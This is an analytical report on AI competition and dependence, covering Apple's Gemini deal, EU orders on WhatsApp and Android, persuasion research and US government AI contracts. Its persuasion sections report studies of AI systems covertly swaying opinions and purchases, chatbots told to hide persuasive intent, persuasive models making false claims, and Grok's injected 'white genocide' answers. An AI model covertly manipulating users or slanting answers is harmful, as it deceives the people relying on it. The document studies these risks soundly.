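Apple has since chosen Google for AI too. In January 2026, the two companies announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's AI models, including those behind a new version of Siri, on Google's Gemini. iPhone owners will therefore depend on Google's technology even if they have never opened the Gemini app. A ban on exclusive deals doesn't prevent this, because Apple can still choose a single supplier.

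The agreement may give Google less power than a search default does. Apple runs the assistant that people see and could replace the model behind it without asking them to change anything. Apple can therefore switch unusually easily on behalf of a very large number of people, which gives it a strong bargaining position. It also means that Apple, rather than its users, makes the important decision about whether to leave.

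### Competing assistants in WhatsApp

In October 2025, Meta announced that it would ban all general-purpose AI assistants except its own from WhatsApp. The ban took effect on January 15, 2026. After the European Commission opened an antitrust case, Meta let competitors back in for a fee.

Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said that Meta's access fee was too high for competitors to sustain (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). On June 9, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. The Commission had last used this emergency power in 2019.

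*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" that let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free. Meta has a point about OpenAI, since people can open ChatGPT directly. The argument is weaker for small companies such as Luzia and Poke, which have no comparable audience. In its full decision, the Commission rejected Meta's claim that competitors didn't need WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta appealed in August, and the investigation continues.

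The order came almost five months after the ban took effect. That is a long time for a start-up with no other way to reach its users, but far less than the American search case took. The Commission moved faster by acting before it had proved that Meta broke the law. It therefore risks having forced Meta to give away a service that the company was entitled to charge for.

### Whether opening Android would help

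Easier switching would not be enough on Android phones, because a competing assistant cannot do everything that Gemini does. Gemini can open a food delivery app in the background and place an order, or respond to a spoken phrase while the screen is off. These features need parts of the operating system that Google reserves almost entirely for its own assistant. Someone who installs ChatGPT or Claude on an Android phone therefore gets a less useful assistant, however good the model behind it is.

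Interoperability rules can make it easier to leave an AI product by making competing products work better. In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to competing assistants free of charge, according to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*. About 60% of European mobile users have Android phones. Google must let these features work even when the competing assistant isn't the user's default, so people can properly try a second assistant without giving up the first.

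Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* that Google objects to giving outside apps such deep access to a phone because it could cause a security disaster. Google benefits from this argument, but the danger is real. An assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could empty a bank account if it were malicious or somebody tricked it.

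The Commission responded by letting Google require certification for five of the features, including the ones that let an assistant see a user's data and act in other apps. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because those five features are the most valuable to a competitor, and Google will either certify its competitors itself or approve the organizations that do. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission had insisted that a company in this position must not decide who benefits from interoperability.

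Wolters Kluwer notes that the final decision often specifies a result where the draft had specified a technical interface. Outsiders can test whether an interface works as documented, but will find it much harder to prove that ChatGPT's access to a phone is as good as Gemini's.

Google has until August 2027 to open most of the features, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own spoken phrases at once. The draft had set deadlines in early 2027. By the time competitors get equal access, many Android owners may have had years to settle on Gemini.

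A companion order requires Google to share anonymized search data with competitors, including chatbots that search the web, from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The search researchers' results suggest this may not help competitors much. They estimated that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click from 23.5% to 24.8% for queries new to Bing, and would hardly change market share. A small chatbot company might gain more, because Bing already has plenty of data and each additional batch helps less than the one before.

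### Taking memory and files along

Data portability lowers the cost of switching. If the person in the invented example could move her files and preferences in ten minutes instead of three hours, her cost would fall from $60 to a little over $3, and she would leave for the better assistant. European data protection law already gives people a right to take the personal data they gave one company and move it to another. That right doesn't cover conclusions the company has drawn from the data, which may be much of what makes an assistant feel personal.

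Few people may bother to export their data from an AI product. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) acknowledges that exporting is cumbersome and that most users won't make the effort for an uncertain benefit, though it expects the tools to improve. A button in the new assistant that fetched everything from the old one would be far more useful than a right to download a large file. But both companies would then hold the user's most private conversations unless the first deleted its copy.

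Portability is more promising for firms, which have staff to compare suppliers and can write export terms into a contract. But it doesn't address inattention. Allcott and colleagues estimate that a third of search users never consider switching. If the same is true of assistant users, even a perfect export tool won't get that third to switch.

Screens that ask new users to pick a product don't help much either. The researchers predict that a choice screen in Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points, because most people would pick the name they already knew. They also simulated a rule under which every browser starts with Bing and asks users to choose only after they have tried it. In the simulation, Google's share fell by 15 percentage points, and users were no worse off on average. A similar rule for assistants would probably have less effect, since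 most people have already tried a second assistant.

All these remedies work only if the customer notices a reason to leave. About 60% of Zou's respondents did not know whether their assistant's developer trained its models on their conversations, although more than 80% were concerned about how companies used that data. A slant in an assistant's answers would be even harder to notice, because a user would have to know what a fair answer looked like.

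## Can an AI company steer what its users think and choose?

To sway an election or sell a partner's products, an AI company would need a model that can persuade people, control over what it persuades them of, and an effect that reaches enough people and lasts long enough to matter. Experiments leave little doubt that models can persuade, and events at xAI in 2025 showed how easily someone inside a company can change an assistant's answers. The effect seems to be much smaller in ordinary use than in experiments, although researchers have only begun to measure it.

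### How persuasive AI models are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model told to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. A conversation with the most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved people almost 12 points compared with a control group, and a conversation with Grok 3 moved them 9 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

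How a developer trained its model affected persuasion more than the model's size did. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of training differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. Using ten times as much computing power would add an estimated 1.6 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. The most persuasive approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

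But the more persuasive settings also produced more false claims. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a model using every method they tested would shift people's views by about 16 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people, because telling a model to make things up made it less accurate but no more convincing. The more persuasive models may be less accurate because they make so many claims that they run out of true ones.

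*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments before real elections. In the United States, more than 2,300 people chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Science in Poland, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a scale from 0 to 100, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, the effect was about 10 points. Roughly a third of the US effect remained more than a month later.

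These points measure support for a candidate, not votes, and someone whose support rises from 20 to 23 out of 100 will probably still vote for the other candidate. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the US result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertising.

AI models also persuade better than skilled people, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models sent 294 words almost at once. When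 the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against the AI. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply, rather than from special insight into people.

Conversations with AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In one, a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A company might therefore affect an election by getting one side's supporters to vote, without changing anyone's opinion. But voting takes more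 effort than signing a petition, and nobody knows how much smaller the effect on voting would be.

### Slanted suggestions and product recommendations

The people in these experiments had agreed to a discussion, but a company could also influence users while they are doing something else, such as writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant, based on OpenAI's early GPT-3 model, that suggested ways to continue their sentences, and its suggestions favored one side.

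In a survey after a writing task, 45% of people whose AI writing assistant favored social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without help. An assistant that criticized social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Only 10% of users who agreed with their assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

The same group later tested more divisive subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, on more than 2,500 people. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) found that the assistant's suggestions changed opinions more than the same arguments did as ordinary text. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people moved almost half a point toward the assistant's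 position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of its suggestions. Neither warning them beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift.

Convenience may be part of the explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer of its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. But Jakesch's participants wrote most of their sentences themselves, so they were not just accepting every suggestion.

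Steering what people buy is easier still. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalog. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards, they asked participants which books the system had promoted. They measured detection accuracy as the share of a participant's answers that were right, and anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

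| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

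In an experiment where participants chose a book, a sponsored book's position on the page made little difference, but a chatbot's sales talk nearly tripled the share who chose one. That share was 61.2% without advertising labels and 55.5% with them, a difference small enough to be chance, so labels may do little to protect users. When the chatbot hid its intent to persuade, its sales fell by a third, but participants were much less likely to detect the persuasion. Participants were about as likely to keep their book rather than swap it for a dollar whether or not a chatbot had persuaded them to choose it.

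It is easy to change someone's mind about a cheap e-book. Everyone in the experiment had also come to choose a book, so the chatbot could try to sell one in every conversation, whereas politics comes up far less often.

### Who decides which way an assistant leans

A developer can steer an assistant through its training or through its system prompt, written instructions the model receives before the user's message. Changing the prompt is much quicker than retraining the model. On May 14, 2025, someone at xAI changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers questions on the social network X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to xAI's statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

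For several hours, Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including a question about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said someone had got around its review process to make an unauthorized change. It did not say who (Neowin, 2025). xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly left out sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

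If xAI's account is right, one employee could change what a widely used assistant told all its users, without retraining the model or asking permission. An owner or chief executive could presumably do the same more easily. Outsiders can't tell whether an employee or someone at the top made the change, because only the company has the records.

Users noticed the May change because it was clumsy. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the false statements appeared in answers to unrelated questions. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have seen the answers, and many of them would have had no reason to suspect anything. So although the incident is good evidence that a company can steer the answers users get, it offers little evidence that users will notice.

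An assistant can also lean one way without anyone intending it. Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made less accurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. This held in all three countries and for all 12 models tested. An AI system did most of the fact-checking, so its own leanings could have affected the result, although the researchers compared its ratings with those of people. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know".

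Competition would protect users less if different companies' assistants shared the same slant. If one developer deliberately favored a candidate, its competitors' assistants might offset the effect. But if developers train on much the same text and their models pick up the same slant, a user who switches from ChatGPT to Claude will still encounter it.

The company also decides how far its assistant goes in giving political advice. Before the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary, a liberal Democrat asked Claude how to help stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than City Council member Nithya Raman. Nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted Bass to win, and the voter had asked for strategic advice. But a rule about when to name a candidate, applied across millions of conversations, could affect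 a close primary even if the company's staff had no preference.

### Hidden persuasion in ordinary use

The best evidence on everyday use is a field experiment from the summer of 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the assistant to argue against some participants' views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.

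Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used the normal assistant for eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by an estimated 21 percentage points. The hidden arguments would have shifted it by an estimated 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

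The assistant had few opportunities to discuss basic income. The subject came up in only 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of the people with the altered assistant never encountered it, even after the researchers, worried by the low numbers, added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. They had also chosen basic income because it connects easily with work and money. Abortion, by comparison, came up in 0.04% of conversations.

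Even people who encountered the hidden arguments shifted their views by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. The passages that named basic income ran to about 54 words in a typical conversation with hidden arguments, compared with 212 in a typical open one, and a short aside is probably much less convincing than a sustained argument.

Another test in the same study helps to explain why co-writing had a larger effect. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, and instructed it to be positive about social media with half of them. The instructions moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later. Jakesch and colleagues found a similar effect, 0.2, on the same subject. So an assistant can quietly influence people who are already discussing or writing about a subject, but has trouble when it must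 bring the subject up itself.

Participants with the altered assistant were slightly more likely to call it biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't measurably use it less, but the researchers were paying them to hold at least ten conversations a week. A company that alienated its users would risk losing some of those who knew of an alternative and thought about leaving.

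A determined company could probably influence users more than this study did. Velez and colleagues gave the model only a mild instruction, did not train it to persuade, and could not use years of stored conversations to win a user's trust. But few people have firm opinions about basic income, and the payments and suggested topics created more opportunities to influence people than a company would normally get. The researchers expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

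### Could this decide a close election?

Mor Naaman, who worked on both co-writing studies, told Science News that to change the outcome of an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania." Suppose a state has 5 million voters, 2 million of whom use the same assistant, and one candidate is about to win by 40,000 votes. Suppose the assistant's developer secretly tells it to favor the candidate who is behind. If 20,000 of the leader's supporters switch sides, the result is a tie.

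| Invented example | Votes switched |
|---|---|
| One user in 100 switches, as in the estimate for basic income | 20,000 |
| The effect is half as large, because voters have firmer views on candidates | 10,000 |
| A competing assistant with half as many users pushes equally hard the other way | 5,000 |
| Both developers stop a month before the vote to avoid being caught, and a third of the effect lasts | About 1,700 |

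In the first row, a tiny average effect is enough to tie the election, even if nobody changes their mind dramatically. In the last row, the effect would change the result only in an extraordinarily close race. The starting figure is also very uncertain. The field experiment's margin of error runs from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.7, or from 32,000 votes in the wrong direction to 74,000 in the intended one.

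Another way to estimate the effect is to count the conversations that could change a vote. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. If the 2 million users each had ten conversations a week for eight weeks, they would ask for about 16,000 recommendations. If slanted answers changed one in ten of those votes, 1,600 votes would switch. The users would also have about 800,000 conversations about elections more generally, and changing one vote per hundred of those would add 8,000. Claude's users may be unusual, but based on these numbers, slanted answers seem able to decide only very close contests.

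Political use rises when people have a vote to cast. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that the political share of conversations rose by about 20% in states with primaries in May 2026. Only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, and most produced explanations or analysis. But an explanation can also be slanted, and users may be less on guard against it than against an endorsement.

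Vargiu and Nai note that voters in real campaigns hear many competing messages and can avoid or ignore a source. They put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The influence may also fade quickly. In the field experiment, it was larger among people who had a chance to discuss basic income within a day of the final survey than among those who had one within a week, though the groups may have differed in other ways.

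Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, concludes that AI is unlikely to shape election results significantly in the near future. He worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions. His conclusion seems right for a US presidential election, where most voters have already made up their minds, but it is less certain for a primary or a ballot measure. Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, and a model arguing for the measure moved strong opponents by almost 15 points out of 100.

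An AI company might have more to gain from policies that affect it directly. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly for this reason, since a nonprofit chaired by Sam Altman has studied it as a response to jobs lost to AI. Few voters have firm views on who should inspect frontier models, so an assistant might sway them easily. But few will ask an assistant about it, so secretly persuading the general public is an inefficient way to influence AI regulation. Influencing the few officials and journalists who do ask could be more effective, though no experiment has tested this.

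### Outside audits and published instructions

An assistant persuades people through its answers, so outsiders can in principle detect a slant by reading them. An auditor might ask for the best case for each of two candidates and compare the quality, or ask the same questions every week and look for sudden changes. If a model raised a subject in 3.4% of conversations, as in the field experiment, an auditor who held 500 realistic conversations would expect to see it about 17 times. A broad lean to the left or right would be easier to find because it would affect more answers.

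Short-lived changes are harder to catch. The May change to Grok lasted only hours, and a company could slant its answers for just the last week of a campaign, so auditors would have to test continuously and publish quickly. An assistant that stores information about its users might also answer an auditor's test questions fairly while slanting its answers to users with a long history. Salvi and colleagues warn that auditing is difficult without access to a system's objectives and logs, which only the developer can provide.

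Companies do test their own models. Before the 2026 midterms, Anthropic ran more than 600 prompts about candidates, polling and voting procedures to check whether Claude would search the web for current information. Such tests could prevent many honest mistakes, but they offer little protection against deliberate steering by the company that runs them. Checking whether a model looks up the news also doesn't show whether it treats both sides fairly.

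After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised extra checks on changes to them and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. At the time, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major developers to publish their prompts, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. In July 2025, outsiders could see that xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims shortly before it began posting praise for Hitler. Publishing the prompts gave critics a likely cause to investigate, but it didn't prevent the posts.

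Outsiders also can't confirm that a published prompt is the one in use, and an employee who could bypass the review process in May might also have bypassed publication. Nor does the prompt show what a model learned in training. The two versions of GPT-4o that differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness could have run on identical instructions. Vargiu and Nai therefore want companies to disclose what they trained their models to achieve, as well as what the models say.

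Audits and published prompts would work better together. Auditors could test whether an assistant follows its published prompt. If Grok's published prompt didn't mention South Africa but its answers kept returning to the subject, the public would know something was wrong, even if xAI never explained who had changed the prompt.

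## Do cheap government contracts create dependence?

Critics of recent US deals argue that nearly free trials get around the protections government agencies have against depending on an AI supplier. Agencies employ people to compare suppliers, can ask for competing bids, and can write exit terms into contracts, so they should find it easier than individuals do to leave a product. But an official spending one dollar has little reason to hold a competition or bargain over what happens afterwards. During the trial, employees store projects in the assistant and get used to it, and engineers connect it to the agency's records. By the time the supplier charges a normal price, the agency finds it as hard to switch as any other large customer does.

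All of this can happen without the supplier planning it. A trial is also a sensible way for an agency to find out whether a product is useful before spending much on it.

### The one-dollar offers

The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, negotiates software prices for the whole government through a program called OneGov, instead of having each agency make its own deal with a reseller. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organizations, for $1 a year. The previous contract price was $191 a year per user, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*.

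Six days later, GSA (2025) announced that Claude would also cost $1 per agency and that Anthropic would provide technical help to build it into agencies' work. Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency, and GSA later added xAI's Grok for 42 cents.

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). At the promotional prices, those orders would have earned the developers about $120 in total. A GSA official said the orders had made the tools available to about 3.4 million people. OpenAI said it had more than a million users in federal, state and local government, but its announcement, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), counts employees who "have access". Neither figure measures how many people use an assistant every day, which would be a better guide to dependence.

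Much of the claimed saving is probably a discount on AI products the government would otherwise not have bought. GSA (2026) says OneGov has saved the government about $1.68 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI deals covering roughly 3.5 million federal employees. At the old ChatGPT price, $1.4 billion would buy about 7.3 million annual subscriptions, or about two for each of those employees. Some of the other products may have cost more, but agencies would hardly have bought this much AI at full price.

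GSA never presented the prices as permanent. One of its officials said in August 2026 that they would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). On October 1, OpenAI began charging agencies for ChatGPT by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, at half the normal price until the end of 2028. It also waived a monthly license fee of $15 per user and extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments, which makes about 23 million public employees eligible.

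Claude followed at the end of October with a 40% discount on usage, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Google has twice extended its offer of Gemini at 47 cents per agency, most recently to February 28, 2027, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

### How an agency's bill could change

Suppose an agency gives ChatGPT to 10,000 employees. At normal prices, usage would cost $4 a month for each of the 9,000 light users and $100 a month for each of the 1,000 heavy users. These usage figures are invented, but the $191 subscription, the 50% discount and the $15 license fee are real.

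| Stage | Calculation | Annual bill |
|---|---|---|
| Old subscription | 10,000 × $191 | $1,910,000 |
| One-dollar offer | Flat price for the agency | $1 |
| Half-price usage | Half of $1,632,000 | $816,000 |
| Half-price usage, after 1,000 light users become heavy users | Half of $2,784,000 | $1,392,000 |
| Full price from 2029, with the license fee restored | $2,784,000 + $1,800,000 | $4,584,000 |

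Even after the price rises from $1 to $816,000, the agency would pay less than half of what the old subscription cost. A price rise from almost nothing is therefore weak evidence that a supplier is exploiting anyone. The agency faces a greater risk at the end of 2028, when its bill could more than triple even if its staff's use of ChatGPT stays the same. OpenAI might offer another discount, or competition might force it to, and falling AI prices might offset part of the increase.

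In the example, one employee in ten accounts for almost three-quarters of the usage cost. Real agencies may be similar. A GSA official told MeriTalk that federal usage data showed a wide gap between heavy and light users, and argued that agencies should therefore pay by use. An agency whose staff rarely open ChatGPT will now pay very little.

Paying by use makes an agency's bill hard to predict. FedScoop cites a warning from the research firm Forrester that a small group of "power users" can cause a budget problem because they have found AI useful. An agency can cap its spending, and OpenAI provides controls for this, but the cap will be painful to enforce if the heavy users have reorganized their work around the assistant.

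Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, thinks this kind of habit is the main hidden drawback of OneGov. She doubts that the deals make it technically hard for agencies to switch products, but she said in a webinar that she "would weep" if she had to delete her own Claude account and the projects in it. Employees may also keep using a tool after their agency stops. In a Thomson Reuters survey that FedScoop cites, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organization had not approved.

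### Microsoft's free security upgrade

An offer that Microsoft made to federal agencies in 2021 has already gone from free trial to renewal. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian hackers had exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal data from federal agencies. President Biden asked technology companies to help improve the government's defenses, and Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. It also let agencies use its most secure software license, the G5, free for up to a year, and sent consultants to install the software and train staff.

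ProPublica reported that Microsoft's salespeople had tried for years to sell the G5 to agencies, which balked at the price and often had security products from other companies. After the free period, every Defense Department customer that had taken the offer, including all the military branches, began paying for the G5 when it renewed in 2022 and 2023, according to former salespeople. Many civilian agencies did the same. The G5's retail price was nearly 60% higher than that of the G3, which many federal employees had used before.

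The former salespeople said that Microsoft had planned for this. They expected few agencies to undo the work of installing the upgrade, and a vice president asked for forecasts of which ones would end up paying. They advised agencies to cancel competing security products that the G5 made redundant. Two competitors, Trellix and Proofpoint, told ProPublica that they had lost federal business. Microsoft also hoped the upgrade would lead agencies to use more of Azure, its cloud service, which charges by use.

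Microsoft replied that its "sole goal" was to meet an urgent government request for better security. It said agencies had no obligation to buy anything afterwards, could use other suppliers, and kept the upgrade because it worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested several suppliers' products.

The renewals are consistent with either account. Agencies that had refused to pay for the G5 before the trial were willing to pay for it afterwards. They may have learned that it was good, as some Google users did after trying Bing, SolarWinds may have persuaded them that they needed better protection, or they may have found it too expensive to leave. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and one who spoke openly now works for Trellix. Still, several people who sold the upgrade described the cost of leaving as part of the plan, and their accounts are better evidence of dependence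 than the renewals alone.

Contracting experts told ProPublica that the offer let Microsoft avoid the open competition that federal law generally requires. An agency that accepts a product for free or for a dollar has nothing to put out to bid, and by the time the price rises, competitors must persuade it to replace something its staff already use.

In April 2026, ProPublica presented Microsoft's offer as a warning about the OneGov deals. The comparison is fair, but Microsoft started from a much stronger position. Millions of federal employees already used Windows, Word and Outlook, and the G5 replaced several competitors' products at once. No AI developer has a comparable position in federal offices through its assistant alone. Agencies could also get assistants from four developers for a dollar or less each.

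### Protections in the new contracts

Having several suppliers is the government's best protection, and the new pricing makes it easier to use more than one. Agencies have no minimum spend on ChatGPT or Claude, so they can move work to a competitor without paying for unused subscriptions. In *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026), the Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that advises governments on purchasing, lists terms of five years or more without a cheap way out as a common trap. By that standard, a 27-month offer with no spending commitment is a good contract.

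GSA also obtained some terms that a small agency negotiating alone might not have. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) lists the government's right to OpenAI's most favorable pricing, a requirement that GSA receive data on usage and savings, and a review after one year. The usage data should help GSA negotiate the next deal by showing which agencies rely on ChatGPT and how much, though OpenAI will also know this.

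The trial also had benefits. A NASA procurement official said at the August forum that OneGov had been "tremendous" for proving the value of AI, and GSA said that some agencies had used its deals to negotiate their own contracts. GSA also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try several developers' models for the same task, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026). An agency that uses models through a shared platform can change supplier more easily than one whose staff keep everything in ChatGPT. However, USAi was once free and now charges a platform fee plus the cost of usage, according to FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*.

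The Federation of American Scientists warns that when many governments share a contract, a bad term binds them all. This risk matters more now that small towns can buy ChatGPT on the terms GSA negotiated. A town with no AI specialist gets a much better price than it could have negotiated alone, but it will have little bargaining power in 2029 if GSA fails to get another discount.

None of these protections sets the price after 2028. Tillipman argues that agencies should have settled such terms during the trial, because "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". She seems to have been too pessimistic about the first renewal. The renewed offers for ChatGPT and Claude both included large discounts and required no minimum spending, perhaps because each developer knew that agencies could turn to the others. The next renewal will be a harder test of agencies' leverage, since they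 will have had more than three years to build systems around these products.

### GSA's proposed AI clause

The government can also use its purchasing power to set rules for AI companies. In June 2026, GSA proposed an AI clause for its technology contracts, after an earlier draft drew strong objections. According to an industry coalition, contractors would have to guarantee that a model is neutral, prevent its developer's staff from reviewing content, and disclose intermediate steps the model takes to produce an answer. They would also have to pass some of these duties on to the developer.

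Most of the companies' objections are to that last requirement. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, whose software runs other companies' models, calls it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control and wants GSA to withdraw the rule. The chipmaker Nvidia objects that the publisher of an open-weight model may have no relationship with the government and never see its data. If such a publisher can't meet the requirements, agencies won't be able to buy products that use its model.

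Nvidia benefits from wide use of open-weight models, which run on its chips, but its objection is serious. A rule excluding these models would take away a fallback that no developer can withdraw. OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell closed models, joined Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 200 other companies in a letter defending open ones.

Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, writes that the draft clause addressed real problems, including weak exit rights, too little power to test products and unchecked dependence on suppliers. But she thinks GSA put too much into one clause, including conditions based on politics rather than a buyer's needs. Under the clause's "unbiased AI principles", for example, a government that decides which answers count as unbiased could pressure developers to slant their assistants toward its own views, and a developer with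 large federal contracts would have a financial reason to comply.

Some companies say they may sell to agencies without going through GSA if the clause stays as it is. That would weaken OneGov, whose bargaining power comes from buying for all agencies. Suppliers also have some choice about their customers, especially when the government makes up little of their sales.

### America.gov and the public

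Most of these contracts affect the public only indirectly, through the work of officials. America.gov, the AI-powered website that Trump launched in September 2026, puts AI between citizens and government services. Trump also signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site, according to *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (Robles, 2026).

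Every service an agency connects to America.gov adds to the work of replacing the technology behind it. How much work it adds depends on the design. If the government owns the connections and can use them with any developer's model, it can change suppliers without the public noticing, much as Apple could change the model behind Siri. If the connections work only with one company's tools, the government would have to rebuild them service by service while people still needed their benefits and passports.

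People who use America.gov also can't switch to a competitor the way a ChatGPT user can switch to Claude, because only one government issues their passport. If the site became the only practical way to reach an agency, a mistake or slant in its answers would affect everyone who needed that agency. Keeping offices, phone lines and ordinary web pages open would limit the damage and give the government an alternative in a dispute with its supplier.

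### Signs of dependence

One sign that an agency has become dependent on a product is that it stops asking for competing bids. Renewing a contract is weaker evidence, because the agency may simply like the product. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave its staff ChatGPT in 2025 and added Claude that December, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. In October 2026, with the one-dollar offer for Claude about to end, HHS said it would give Anthropic a temporary contract without a competition.

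HHS wrote that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarizing and data analysis. In FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), Tillipman calls this an apparent admission of dependence, since these are fairly general chatbot services. Among the alternatives, ChatGPT was available at half price, and Gemini still cost 47 cents for a whole agency. Earlier in the year, the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, had begun moving its own chatbot from Claude to Gemini after the Trump administration banned Anthropic's products across the government in a dispute over military use.

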